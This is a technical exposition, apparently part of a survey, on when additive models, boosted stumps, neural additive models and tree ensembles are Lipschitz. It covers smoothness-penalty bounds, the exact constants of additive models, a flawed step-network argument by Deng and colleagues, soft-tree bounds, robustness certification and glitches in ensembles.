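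The theorem requires $L$ to be a true upper bound, but software can compute it incorrectly. A common method for calculating a spectral norm approaches the correct value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-workers found exploitable errors of this general kind in the program that Leino and colleagues had released. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

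## Generalized additive models: what a smoothness penalty does and does not bound

Even on a bounded range, a smoothness penalty does not limit the slope of each curve in an additive model without a further premise. Additive models look like the safest of the four classes because statisticians deliberately fit them to be smooth, and Deng and colleagues argue that the penalty does limit the slopes, which makes the curves, and therefore their sum, Lipschitz. The sum rule justifies only the step from the curves to their sum.

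### Slope and variation in slope

Let $g$ be one of the curves, defined on an interval of length $\ell$, and let $J=\int g''(u)^2\,du$ be the integral in its smoothness penalty. The slopes at two points $s<t$ differ by the integral of $g''$ between them, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|g'(t)-g'(s)|=\Big|\int_s^t g''(u)\,du\Big|\le\sqrt{t-s}\,\Big(\int_s^t g''(u)^2du\Big)^{1/2}\le\sqrt{\ell J}.$$

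This limits how much the slope can vary, but not how large it is. With $\ell=1$ and $J=4$, a curve with slope 3 at some point has a slope between 1 and 5 everywhere. Another curve with the same penalty can have slope 1,003 at some point, and its slope is then between 1,001 and 1,005 everywhere. Adding a straight line to a curve never changes $J$, however steep the line, so $J$ and $\ell$ alone cannot bound the slope.

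A limit on the size of the curve closes the gap. Suppose that $|g|\le M$ on the interval. Between the two ends $g$ changes by at most $2M$, so its average slope is at most $2M/\ell$ in absolute value. By the mean value theorem, the slope equals this average at some point, and everywhere else it differs from it by at most $\sqrt{\ell J}$. Hence

$$|g'(t)|\le\frac{2M}{\ell}+\sqrt{\ell J}\quad\text{for all }t.$$

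With $\ell=1$, $M=1$ and $J=4$ the bound is $2+2=4$.

Both terms are necessary. The first excludes steep lines, which would soon leave the band between $-M$ and $M$, and the second excludes fast oscillations inside it. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1 but has slopes of up to 1,000, and its $J$ on the unit interval is about $5\times10^{11}$.

We can tighten the bound slightly by averaging the differences between $g'(t)$ and the slopes at all the other points. The second term then becomes $\sqrt{\ell J/3}$, and the bound in the example falls to about 3.15. No smaller bound holds for these values of $\ell$, $M$ and $J$, because the cubic $-1+1.42u+0.58u^3$ (with rounded coefficients) rises from $-1$ to $1$ on the unit interval, has $J=4$, and its slope at $u=1$ equals this bound.

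### Where limits on J and M come from

The fitting procedure limits $J$, because it minimizes the squared errors and the weighted penalties $\lambda_jJ_j$ together. The best purely linear model is one of the candidates, and it pays no penalty. If its squared errors add up to $R$, the winning model costs at most $R$ in total, so

$$J_j\le\frac{R}{\lambda_j}.$$

With $R=20$ and $\lambda_j=5$, this gives $J_j\le4$, as in the example. The guarantee weakens as $\lambda_j$ shrinks, and statisticians usually choose $\lambda_j$ automatically from the data.

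With only one input, the data also limit the size of the curve, because the squared errors of the fitted model sum to at most $R$. If $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest inputs in the data, with responses $y_a$ and $y_b$, then $|g(b)-g(a)|\le|y_b-y_a|+\sqrt{2R}$. Dividing by $\ell=b-a$ bounds the average slope, as $2M/\ell$ did before. A fitted curve in one input is therefore Lipschitz on the range of the data, but the squared-error term, not the smoothness penalty, excludes steep lines.

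This reasoning fails with several inputs, because the data constrain only the sum of the curves. Suppose two surveyors measure the floor area of each flat, and their figures $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every flat in the data. Adding $cx_1$ to the first curve and $-cx_2$ to the second changes neither the fitted values nor the penalties, for any $c$, so equally good fits can have arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant can also be large when the figures only nearly agree. Suppose $x_1-x_2$ is $0.01$ for half of the flats and $-0.01$ for the rest, and the first half happens to have rents 0.5 higher. If nothing else affects the rent, a heavily penalized fit will include $25x_1-25x_2$, because $25\times0.02=0.5$. This term never exceeds 0.25 in size on the data, but its Lipschitz constant is $25\sqrt2\approx35$.

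Limiting each curve separately avoids this. *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) describes a method that starts from an unconstrained fit, then refits the model with a lower and an upper bound on every curve. Each curve must be centred (average zero), because otherwise one could add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another. The method is meant to keep the whole prediction within given limits, but its bounds on the separate curves also supply an $M$ for each.

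Another way is to bound a norm that counts more than curvature. A common choice in the theory of splines is $\|g\|^2=g(0)^2+g'(0)^2+J$, for an interval that starts at 0. If this norm is at most $B$, the slope is at most $B\sqrt{1+\ell}$. Appendix B of the paper by Deng and colleagues describes the curves as having "bounded norm", which would supply the missing premise if the norm is of this kind, but their argument in Appendix E.1 doesn't use it. The argument would also need a limit on the readout weights $\beta_j$, because their model is $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jh_j(x_j)$ and $\beta_j$ multiplies the slope of $h_j$. In their experiments, they put a normal prior on the weights, centred on the estimates from an ordinary additive fit. This discourages weights far from those estimates, so if the fitted curves are steep, the prior favours steep curves.

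For a single fitted model, a computer can find the steepest slope of each cubic spline directly, without any of these bounds. A cubic spline consists of cubic pieces that join at points called knots, and its slope on each piece is quadratic. The steepest point is therefore at a knot or at the turning point of one of these quadratics, so only those points need checking. Bounds in terms of $M$ and $J$ are useful for statements about every model that a procedure might produce, such as the one that the theorem of Deng and colleagues requires.

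### Outside the range of the data

The bound above holds on an interval, and $\sqrt{\ell J}$ grows without limit as the interval gets longer. On the whole line, even a finite $J$ does not bound the slope. For example, a smooth curve that grows like $t^{1.4}$ for large $t$ has a second derivative that shrinks like $t^{-0.6}$, fast enough for the integral of its square to be finite, but its slope grows like $t^{0.4}$.

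The curve that minimizes squared error plus the smoothness penalty is a natural cubic spline, which is a cubic spline with knots at the data points that continues as a straight line on both sides of the data. The ends are straight because there is nothing to fit beyond the outermost data points, so the penalty is smallest when the curve has no curvature there. The slope is continuous at the outermost knots, so each straight end keeps the slope the curve has at its knot. The steepest slope on the range of the data is therefore the steepest slope anywhere, and a Lipschitz bound for that range holds on the whole real line.

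A spline without this property may continue its last cubic piece beyond the data. Its slope then eventually grows like the square of the distance from the data, so the curve is only locally Lipschitz.

### From the curves to the whole model

Let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of the $j$-th curve on its interval. The sum rule bounds the constant of the model by $L_1+\dots+L_d$. For an additive model on a box, where each input can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, the exact Euclidean constant is

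$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sqrt{L_1^2+\dots+L_d^2}.$$

It cannot be larger, because

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\sum_jL_j|x_j-y_j|\le\Big(\sum_jL_j^2\Big)^{1/2}\|x-y\|_2 .$$

It cannot be smaller either, because each curve has a point where its slope is as close to $L_j$ in size as we like, and in a box we can set every input to such a point at once. The length of the gradient there is as close as we like to the right-hand side.

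If the curves for floor area, distance and age have constants 2, 3 and 6, the model's constant is $\sqrt{4+9+36}=7$. The sum rule gives 11, which is the exact constant when we measure the input change by its largest entry, since all three inputs can then move by the full amount. For the sum of absolute changes it is 6, the largest of the three. (The inputs should be on comparable scales first, because measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres divides its constant by 1,000.)

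When inputs depend on each other, the possible inputs don't fill the box. The formula still gives a valid bound, but it may be too large because the combination at which every curve is steepest may never occur. The formula also requires that no two terms share an input. Some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs, such as $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$. If the model already has a term in $x_1$, the two slopes may add up or cancel, so only the sum rule applies directly.

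The same separation lets us find the exact highest and lowest values of an additive model on a box. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that one can maximize each curve separately and add the results. The computation time is proportional to the number of inputs and, for splines, to the number of knots in each curve. This gives an exact robustness test for changes of at most $\varepsilon$ in every input. If the sign of the score decides the class and the score at $x$ is positive, the prediction is robust if the lowest score on the box of half-width $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is also positive. No comparably fast exact method exists for general neural networks.

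### Link functions

The function that turns the sum of the curves into the final prediction also affects the Lipschitz constant. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the general form $g(\mathbb E[y\mid x])=f(x)$, where $g$ is a link function, so the predicted mean is $g^{-1}(f(x))$. The prediction's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the Lipschitz constants of $f$ and $g^{-1}$.

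For a yes-or-no outcome, the model usually turns a score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of this function is $p(1-p)$, which is at most $\tfrac14$. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 7, the predicted probability therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.75.

For counts, such as the number of insurance claims in a year, statisticians usually predict $e^s$, where $s$ is the model's score. The slope of the exponential is also $e^s$, which is unbounded, so even the simplest such model, $e^x$, is not Lipschitz on the whole line. If the score never exceeds $B$ on a box, the prediction's Lipschitz constant there is at most $e^B$ times the score's. For $e^x$ on $[0,10]$, the constant is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$.

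A certificate for a classifier should use the score rather than the probability. Suppose the score is 4 with Lipschitz constant 1, and a probability above one half means "yes". The score has to fall by 4 to change the answer, so the certified radius is 4. The probability is about 0.982 and has to fall by 0.482. Dividing by the probability's Lipschitz bound of $\tfrac14$ gives a radius of only 1.93, because that bound is the logistic function's slope at a score of 0, and the function is much flatter at 4.

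### Explainable boosting machines

An additive model can use small decision trees instead of splines to build its curves, as in the explainable boosting machine that *InterpretML* (2019) describes. Training works on one input at a time and cycles through the inputs many times, with a very low learning rate so that their order does not matter. The curve for each input is the sum of all its trees. To make a prediction, the software looks up one value for each input and adds the values.

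As *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) notes, an additive model's curves are piecewise constant when they are built from trees. Each curve jumps at the trees' thresholds, so the model's Lipschitz constant is infinite unless all its curves are flat. The additive form is therefore not enough to make a model Lipschitz.

Explainable boosting machines are attractive partly because their curves can jump. According to *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), they outperform traditional additive models because their curves capture finer detail. Wei and colleagues trained one on US mortgage applications. Its score, the estimated log-odds of approval, fell abruptly at a debt-to-income ratio of about 50% and at loans of 80% and 100% of the property's value. If lenders apply cut-offs at these figures, a smooth curve would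 blur them.

Other jumps may be artefacts. In a model that predicts high incomes from US census data, Wei and colleagues found that the curve for capital losses dips between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars, even though people who report such losses usually have high incomes.

They found it by searching for the input at which the model differs most from a trusted reference model. They call this largest difference the maximum deviation. The reference was a small decision tree, which predicts a constant on each leaf, so they only had to compare that constant with the additive model's highest and lowest values on the leaf. They searched boxes of varying size around the test examples. For the mortgage model, the deviation was larger on the boxes than on the examples alone, so testing only the examples would have missed the worst cases. Once the boxes were large enough for categorical features to change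 value, the deviation was as large as on the entire input space.

Dividing the inputs into more bins had little effect on the maximum deviation. Wei and colleagues explain that this may sharpen the resolution of the step curves but doesn't widen their range. The range of a step curve can therefore be informative even though its Lipschitz constant is infinite. But a large deviation is not necessarily an error. In one case the reference tree gave the same approval probability to a wide range of applicants, and the additive model sensibly gave lower ones to applicants with high debts and low incomes.

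A fitted model can have jumps even when it accurately estimates a Lipschitz relationship. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, study a variant that averages its trees instead of adding them up. They prove that if the true relationship is additive and Lipschitz in $p$ inputs, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $p\,n^{-2/3}$ as the number $n$ of examples grows, which is the best possible rate. With 1,000 times as much data, the error is 100 times smaller. But an average of finitely many trees still has jumps. A staircase with $k$ equal steps can follow the line $g(x)=x$ on the unit interval with an error of at most $1/(2k)$, yet its Lipschitz constant is infinite for every $k\ge2$. The staircase's values at $x$ and $y$ do differ by at most $|x-y|+1/k$, so for changes much larger than a step, it behaves almost like the line.

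### Exact robustness of boosted stumps

Step curves can have robustness guarantees of another kind. A decision stump is a tree with a single threshold on a single input, so a sum of stumps is an additive model with piecewise constant curves. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives an exact robustness test for such a classifier when an attacker can change every input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker's best change to one input does not depend on the changes to the others. For each input, the algorithm therefore sorts the thresholds within reach, adds up the effects of crossing them one after another and keeps the lowest total. The running time grows as $T\log T$ for $T$ stumps.

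For example, let the first curve be $0.5$ for $x_1\ge0.45$ and $-0.5$ below, and let the second be $1$ for $x_2\ge0.6$ and $-1$ below. At the point $(0.5,\,0.8)$ the score is 1.5. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ an attacker can push $x_1$ below its threshold but can lower $x_2$ only to 0.7, so the lowest possible score is 0.5 and the predicted class cannot change. It changes only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.2, so we know the exact distance at which the prediction fails even though the Lipschitz constant is infinite.

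Ordinary training can leave the decision boundary very close to some training points, as it does for stumps in an illustration by Andriushchenko and Hein. Their method instead minimizes the worst-case loss within $\varepsilon$ of every example. For a fixed threshold, this is a convex problem in the two output values of the new stump. In the illustration, both models classify every training point correctly, but their method puts the boundary much further away.

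The choice of norm matters much more here than for smooth curves. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that the exact robustness test is NP-complete for every $p$-norm with finite $p$, including the Euclidean norm. In these norms, the attacker has one perturbation budget for all the inputs. Crossing a threshold uses part of the budget and lowers the score by some amount, so the attacker has to choose the best set of crossings that fits within the budget. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The same paper gives a polynomial-time method that never certifies a non-robust prediction but may fail to certify a robust one.

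### Neural additive models

As *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) explains, neural additive models replace each spline with a small neural network that takes a single input.

With ReLU activations, each curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, so it is Lipschitz on the whole line and its constant is the slope of the steepest piece. The square-root formula then gives the exact constant of the whole model. But the constant may be very large. Two hidden units can compute $1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.001)$, which rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001.

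A smoothness penalty computed from the second derivative at a sample of points would not constrain a ReLU curve. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the curve's kinks, where it does not exist, so the computed penalty would be zero for almost any sample, however steep or jagged the curve. The software would have to penalize the slopes directly or limit the weights instead.

*Neural Additive Image Model* also adds a term for an image, which another network first compresses into a short list of numbers. The square-root formula still holds for groups of inputs if the image term shares no input with the others. But that term's Lipschitz constant is that of a network with many inputs, which is much harder to find than the steepest slope of a curve.

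### A Lipschitz-constrained network inside a linear model

Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, use a Lipschitz bound to control how far a model may depart from a linear one. An ordinary linear score is $\beta_0+\beta\cdot x$. They replace it with

$$\eta(x)=\beta_0+\beta\cdot\big(x+\nu(x)\big),$$

where $\nu$ is a neural network whose Lipschitz constant must stay below a limit $c$ that the user chooses. With $c=0$ the network can only output a constant, and the model is linear. With $c<1$ the $i$-th entry of $x+\nu(x)$ always increases with $x_i$. The score as a whole need not be monotone in $x_i$, because $x_i$ can also affect the other entries. Unlike an additive model, this one can therefore represent interactions between inputs.

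The rules for sums and compositions give the score a Lipschitz bound of $\|\beta\|_2(1+c)$ in the Euclidean norm. The constant $c$ limits the departure from a straight line but does not restrict $\beta$, so here too the linear part can be as steep as the data make it. For $\|\beta\|_2=10$, reducing $c$ from 0.99 to 0 only lowers the bound from 19.9 to 10.

Splittgerber and colleagues chose the constraint for interpretability, and they tested both how well the model fits and how much meaning its coefficients keep. On fuel consumption data for 385 cars, small values of $c$ gave most of the improvement over a linear model. A model with $c=0.99$ learned that the effect of horsepower depends on the number of cylinders. An unconstrained network also learned this, but it implied that eight-cylinder cars use less fuel than six-cylinder ones, which the researchers found suspicious.

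The exact Lipschitz constant of $\nu$ in the constrained model was 0.522. Splittgerber and colleagues conclude that the model did not need all the freedom the limit allowed. The small gains from larger limits fit that conclusion, but the constant may also be low because of how they enforced the limit during training. They used a conservative layer-by-layer bound, which can be close to 0.99 when the true constant is much smaller.

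For predicting stroke from the medical records of about 41,000 people, the best limit was much higher, at about 14, although a limit of 1.16 already clearly improved on ordinary logistic regression. In two of the five data splits, the search selected 15, the largest value allowed, so the best limit may be higher still. The coefficients also became harder to interpret. In the car model, each original input accounted for at least 94% of the variance of its transformed version, but in a stroke model with a limit of 13.99, heart disease accounted for 54%.

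## Tree ensembles: why the step-activation rewriting does not make them Lipschitz

An ensemble of finitely many trees is Lipschitz only if it gives every input the same prediction. Each tree has finitely many leaves, so the ensemble can return only finitely many values, and a continuous function on $\mathbb{R}^d$ with finitely many values is constant. Any other ensemble jumps somewhere and has an infinite Lipschitz constant. Deng and colleagues rewrite a tree as a neural network and conclude that tree ensembles are Lipschitz. The rewriting is correct apart from a detail at the thresholds, but it does not imply that the ensemble is Lipschitz.

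### A tree written as a network

Let a tree have leaves $l=1,\dots,D$ with values $\beta_l$, and let $h_l$ be the number of splits on the way from the root to leaf $l$. Split $i$ computes $w_i\cdot x+b_i$, where the vector $w_i$ has a 1 in the position of the input that the split uses and zeros elsewhere, and $-b_i$ is the threshold. Let $S_{il}=1$ if the path to leaf $l$ takes the side above the threshold, and $S_{il}=-1$ if it takes the side below. With the step activation $H$, the tree is

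$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^D\beta_l\,q_l(x),\qquad q_l(x)=H\Big(\sum_{i}H\big(S_{il}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)-h_l\Big),$$

where the inner sum runs over the splits on the path to leaf $l$. Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*, give this formula for trees whose leaves all have the same depth.

Each inner step outputs 1 if $x$ is on the leaf's side of its split. The outer step acts as a logical AND of these outputs. If $x$ is on the leaf's side of all $h_l$ splits, the outer step receives 0 and outputs 1. Otherwise, it receives $-1$ or less and outputs 0.

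Take the small tree that splits at $x_2=2.3$ and then, above that value, at $x_1=7.1$, and give its leaves the values 2, 5 and 9. The formula becomes

$$\begin{aligned}q_1&=H\big(H(2.3-x_2)-1\big),\\ q_2&=H\big(H(x_2-2.3)+H(7.1-x_1)-2\big),\\ q_3&=H\big(H(x_2-2.3)+H(x_1-7.1)-2\big),\end{aligned}$$

and $f=2q_1+5q_2+9q_3$. The table shows what each outer step receives for four inputs.

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Output |
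|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,\,1)$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| $(5,\,3)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| $(8,\,3)$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| $(5,\,2.3)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 7 |

The last row shows a small flaw in the rewriting. At an input exactly on the threshold, $H(x_2-2.3)$ and $H(2.3-x_2)$ both equal 1, so two leaves switch on and the network returns their sum, 7, which the tree never returns.

*Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) avoids this by computing each split only once. For each split, the first layer outputs $+1$ if the input is at or above the threshold and $-1$ if below. Each leaf then adds up the outputs for the splits on its path, with weight $+1$ where the path goes right and $-1$ where it goes left, and subtracts $h_l-\tfrac12$. The total is $\tfrac12$ for the leaf that contains the input and at most $-\tfrac12$ for every other leaf, so only that leaf switches on. A tree with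 $K$ leaves becomes a network with $K-1$ units in the first hidden layer and $K$ in the second.

The idea is much older than either paper. Brent described the same architecture, with second-layer weights of 0 or $\pm1$, in the 1991 paper *Fast Training Algorithms for Multi-layer Neural Nets*, and called the idea "by no means new". To avoid slow training, Brent proposed building a tree quickly, converting it to a network, and using that network directly or as a starting point for ordinary training. Biau and colleagues also used the network as a starting point, for refining random forests.

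Karthikeyan and colleagues wanted to train the tree itself by gradient descent. The AND can also be written as a product of the inner steps, which they prove is equivalent to the sum form. But when sigmoids replace the steps, the product multiplies up to $h$ sigmoids together, and its gradients have very different scales in different directions. The gradient of the sum form has $h$ terms, each with only two sigmoids, so they expected it to be easier to train, and in their experiments it was.

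### Where the argument fails

Deng and colleagues point out that the step activation is bounded and that the hidden weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, "which leads to a Lipschitz function". To test this on the example, compare the inputs $(5,\,2.3+\delta/2)$ and $(5,\,2.3-\delta/2)$. They are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the outputs are 5 and 2, so

$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{\|x-y\|_2}=\frac{3}{\delta}.$$

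The ratio grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, and the same happens at any split where the predictions on the two sides differ.

The composition rule gives no bound here because the step's Lipschitz constant is infinite. The step has bounded height, but the rule requires bounded slope.

The limit on the weights doesn't make the ensemble Lipschitz either. For any positive number $a$, $H(au)=H(u)$, because multiplying by $a$ does not change the sign of $u$. One can therefore scale down the hidden weights and thresholds of any step network until they all lie between $-1$ and $1$, without changing its output. If the argument were valid, every step network would be Lipschitz.

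Deng and colleagues also claim that the function "remains Lipschitz" if a differentiable Lipschitz activation replaces the step. The replacement does make the function Lipschitz, but the function with the step was not Lipschitz. They kept both sentences in the version published at NeurIPS in 2022. The summary of assumptions in that version correctly describes the Lipschitz discussion as covering "decision trees under differentiable approximation", but it does not amend the original sentence about steps.

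### What the premises do establish

The bounded activation gives a bounded output. Away from the thresholds exactly one leaf is on, so a tree's prediction always lies between its smallest and its largest leaf value. If $R$ is the difference between these two values, then

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le R\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

For inputs at least $\delta$ apart, the ratio of output change to input change is therefore at most $R/\delta$, but this bound grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero.

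The prediction is also Lipschitz in the leaf values, but these are parameters, not inputs. If we keep the splits fixed and change each leaf value by at most 0.1, a single tree's prediction changes by at most 0.1. For an ensemble with weights $\alpha_m$, the limit is 0.1 times $\sum_m|\alpha_m|$, which is again 0.1 for a random forest.

The false sentence barely affects the variable-selection method, because Deng and colleagues don't apply the method to hard trees. It wouldn't work on them, since a hard tree has slope 0 almost everywhere and every input would get an importance score of 0. Even a staircase that closely follows the function $x$ has a score of 0, while $x$ itself has a score of 1. They exclude such models with a separate condition that requires slopes that are not zero almost everywhere. In their experiments, they replaced each step with a sigmoid.

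### The Lipschitz bound for soft trees

A soft tree sends every input down both branches of every split, with weights that depend on how far the input is from the threshold. At a split on input $j$ with threshold $t$, the right branch gets weight

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(x_j-t)}}$$

and the left branch gets $1-p$. The number $c$ is the steepness. The weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the output is the weighted average of all the leaf values. Deng and colleagues use this product form. The sum form would behave differently with sigmoids: the outer sigmoid would never receive more than 0, so no leaf could have a weight above $\tfrac12$.

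Suppose that no path has more than $h$ splits and that the leaf values span a range $R$. Then the Lipschitz constant of the soft tree is at most

$$\frac{hcR}{4}.$$

To prove this, start at the root. Let $f_L$ and $f_R$ be the outputs of the left and right subtrees, so that $f=(1-p)f_L+pf_R$. The slope of $p$ in the direction of $x_j$ is $c\,p(1-p)$, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla f=(1-p)\nabla f_L+p\,\nabla f_R+c\,p(1-p)(f_R-f_L)\,e_j,$$

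where $e_j$ is the unit vector for input $j$. The first two terms form a weighted average, which is no longer than the longer of the two gradients. In the last term, $p(1-p)$ is at most $\tfrac14$, and $f_R-f_L$ is at most $R$ in absolute value because both subtrees return averages of leaf values. The root therefore adds at most $cR/4$ to the steepest slope of its subtrees. The same holds at every split further down, and a single leaf has slope 0. After at most $h$ levels the total is at most $hcR/4$. A soft tree is smooth everywhere, so this bound on the gradient is a bound on the Lipschitz constant.

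For a tree with one split the bound is exact, because the slope at the threshold is $cR/4$. For deeper trees it is too large. If no path splits on the same input more than $k$ times, the constant is at most $\sqrt k\,cR/4$. To see this, imagine a walker who starts at the root and turns right at each split with probability $p$. The soft tree's output is the walker's expected leaf value, and its gradient is the covariance of the leaf value with the vector

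$$Z=c\sum_i(r_i-p_i)\,e_{j_i},$$

where the sum runs over the splits on the walker's path and $r_i$ is 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn. The terms are uncorrelated, and each factor $r_i-p_i$ has variance at most $\tfrac14$. In any fixed direction, $Z$ therefore has a standard deviation of at most $c\sqrt k/2$. The leaf value has a standard deviation of at most $R/2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations.

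With six levels and leaf values between 0 and 1, the bounds are as follows.

| Bound for $h=6$, $R=1$ | $c=1$ | $c=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $hcR/4$ | 1.5 | 150 |
| $\sqrt k\,cR/4$, all splits on one input ($k=6$) | 0.61 | 61 |
| $\sqrt k\,cR/4$, no input twice on a path ($k=1$) | 0.25 | 25 |

The bound for an ensemble is the sum of its trees' bounds, each multiplied by the absolute value of that tree's weight. In a random forest the weights add up to 1, so the forest's bound is the average of its trees' bounds, however many trees there are. In boosting the weights can add up to much more than 1. With 100 trees of depth 3, each with weight 0.1 and leaf values spanning a range of 1, the simple bound is $100\times0.1\times3c/4=7.5c$.

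### Soft and hard trees near a split

With a very large $c$, the soft tree is a Lipschitz function that closely approximates the hard tree away from the thresholds, but not near them. At a threshold between leaf values $a$ and $b$, the soft tree with one split returns $(a+b)/2$ for every $c$, while the hard tree returns $a$ on one side and $b$ on the other. Close to the threshold, the two models therefore differ by about $|a-b|/2$. Any continuous function has this problem, because it takes nearly the same value just before and just after the threshold and cannot be close to both $a$ and $b$.

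A larger $c$ only narrows the region in which the models disagree. The weights come within 0.01 of 0 and 1 once the input is at least $\ln(99)/c\approx4.6/c$ from the threshold. This distance is 0.046 for $c=100$ and 4.6 for $c=1$. Deng and colleagues used $c=1$ for continuous inputs in all their experiments, and they drew their continuous synthetic inputs from the interval from $-2$ to $2$, which is shorter than 4.6. With a threshold at 0, the weight of the right branch rises only from 0.12 to 0.88 over that interval, so their soft trees are much smoother than the forests they come from. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that soft trees with a larger $c$ would follow the forest more closely, but warn that the result may be too rough to approximate a continuous function well.

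The choice of $c$ also determines the size of the importance scores. Suppose a split produces a jump of $J$ and the input has a constant density $\rho$ around the threshold. For large $c$, the average squared slope of the soft split is

$$\rho\int\big(cJp(1-p)\big)^2dx=\rho cJ^2\int_0^1p(1-p)\,dp=\frac{\rho cJ^2}{6}.$$

The score grows in proportion to $c$ and has no finite limit as the soft tree approaches the hard one. The ranking of the inputs can still converge, because $c$ scales the scores of all continuous inputs equally. Deng and colleagues evaluated their method by this ranking, so the growth need not harm their results.

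Softening a tree classifier can change the class it predicts. Suppose a single split at 0 has leaf values $-1$ and $3$, and the sign of the output decides the class. The hard tree's predicted class changes at $x=0$. The soft tree returns $-1+4p$, which changes sign when $p=\tfrac14$, or $x=-\ln(3)/c$. For $c=100$ this is $-0.011$, but for $c=1$ it is $-1.1$, so the two trees predict different classes for every input between $-1.1$ and 0. A margin certificate for the soft tree is therefore not a guarantee for the hard tree. Certifying a hard tree requires other methods, such as exact verification or randomized smoothing of the input.

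Making the splits soft also requires more computation. A hard tree of depth 10 evaluates 10 splits to reach one leaf, but a soft tree combines the values of up to 1,024 leaves. Karthikeyan and colleagues reject soft trees for this reason and say that a soft tree is no longer a decision tree. They also report that gradually hardening a soft tree during training significantly reduces accuracy.

### When an algorithm needs the Lipschitz property

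A search method by Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, shows what can go wrong when a model jumps. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a person's data that would reverse a decision, such as a salary increase that would turn a rejected loan application into an approved one. If the person ends up slightly off the suggested values, the decision may switch back. Maragno and colleagues therefore look for the nearest point $x$ that stays on the favourable side under every change $s$ of up to a chosen size:

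$$h(x+s)\ge\tau\quad\text{for all }\|s\|\le\rho,$$

where $h$ is the classifier's score and $\tau$ is the threshold for approval.

Their algorithm keeps a list of changes. In each round it finds the nearest point that withstands every change on the list, then looks for a change that makes this point fail. If it finds one that brings the score more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ below $\tau$, it adds that change to the list and starts another round. Otherwise it stops.

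For a score with Lipschitz constant $L$ on a bounded domain, the algorithm always stops. Suppose the point $x$ fails under the change $s$, so that $h(x+s)<\tau-\varepsilon$. Every later point $x'$ must satisfy $h(x'+s)\ge\tau$. The two scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so $x$ and $x'$ are more than $\varepsilon/L$ apart. A bounded domain can contain only finitely many points that far apart. If $L$ is infinite, the minimum spacing is zero and the proof fails.

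Maragno and colleagues give an example with a single split in which the algorithm never stops. Their classifier approves an input if $x_2\le\tfrac12$, and the point must withstand changes of up to 1 in each coordinate, so the correct solution has $x_2=-\tfrac12$. The score is 0 throughout the rejected region, so all changes that lead to rejection have the same score. The search may then return changes in $x_2$ of $0.75, 0.8125, 0.828, \dots$, which lead to proposed points with $x_2=-0.25, -0.3125, -0.328, \dots$. These values converge to $-\tfrac13$, so they never reach $-\tfrac12$.

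We can avoid this difficulty by replacing the score with a Lipschitz surrogate that gives the same decisions. In the example, $\tau+\tfrac12-x_2$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and is at least $\tau$ for exactly the approved inputs. The worst change is then an increase of 1 in $x_2$, which goes furthest into the rejected region. The next proposed point has $x_2=-\tfrac12$, and the algorithm stops. For other trees, the signed distance to the decision boundary can serve as the surrogate, apart from inputs exactly on the boundary. Unlike a soft tree, this surrogate does not move the boundary, but it does not preserve the tree's scores. Maragno and colleagues prove that their method, which does not require a differentiable model, converges for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks.

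### Jumps in trained ensembles

The Lipschitz constant does not distinguish between sensible jumps and harmful ones, because it is infinite in both cases. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, propose a finer measure. They define a glitch as a place where the output goes down and up again, or up and down again, while one input rises slightly. For three points $x^-,x,x^+$ in increasing order along that input, its magnitude is

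$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\;|f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{\|x^+-x^-\|}.$$

A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has no glitch of magnitude above $L/2$. If the outer points are a distance $d$ apart, the middle point is within $d/2$ of one of them, so at least one of the two changes in the function's value is at most $Ld/2$.

A single split has an infinite Lipschitz constant but no glitch, because its output changes in only one direction. If the output rises by 0.3 at one threshold and falls by 0.3 at another 0.01 away, the glitch magnitude can be arbitrarily close to 30. The magnitude is therefore finite for a tree, and it distinguishes a cut-off from a narrow spike.

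Chandra and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble to estimate the probability that a breast lump is malignant. They then raised one input, the number of concave points on the cells' outlines, and held the others fixed. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk, but within a tiny range the predicted probability fell sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

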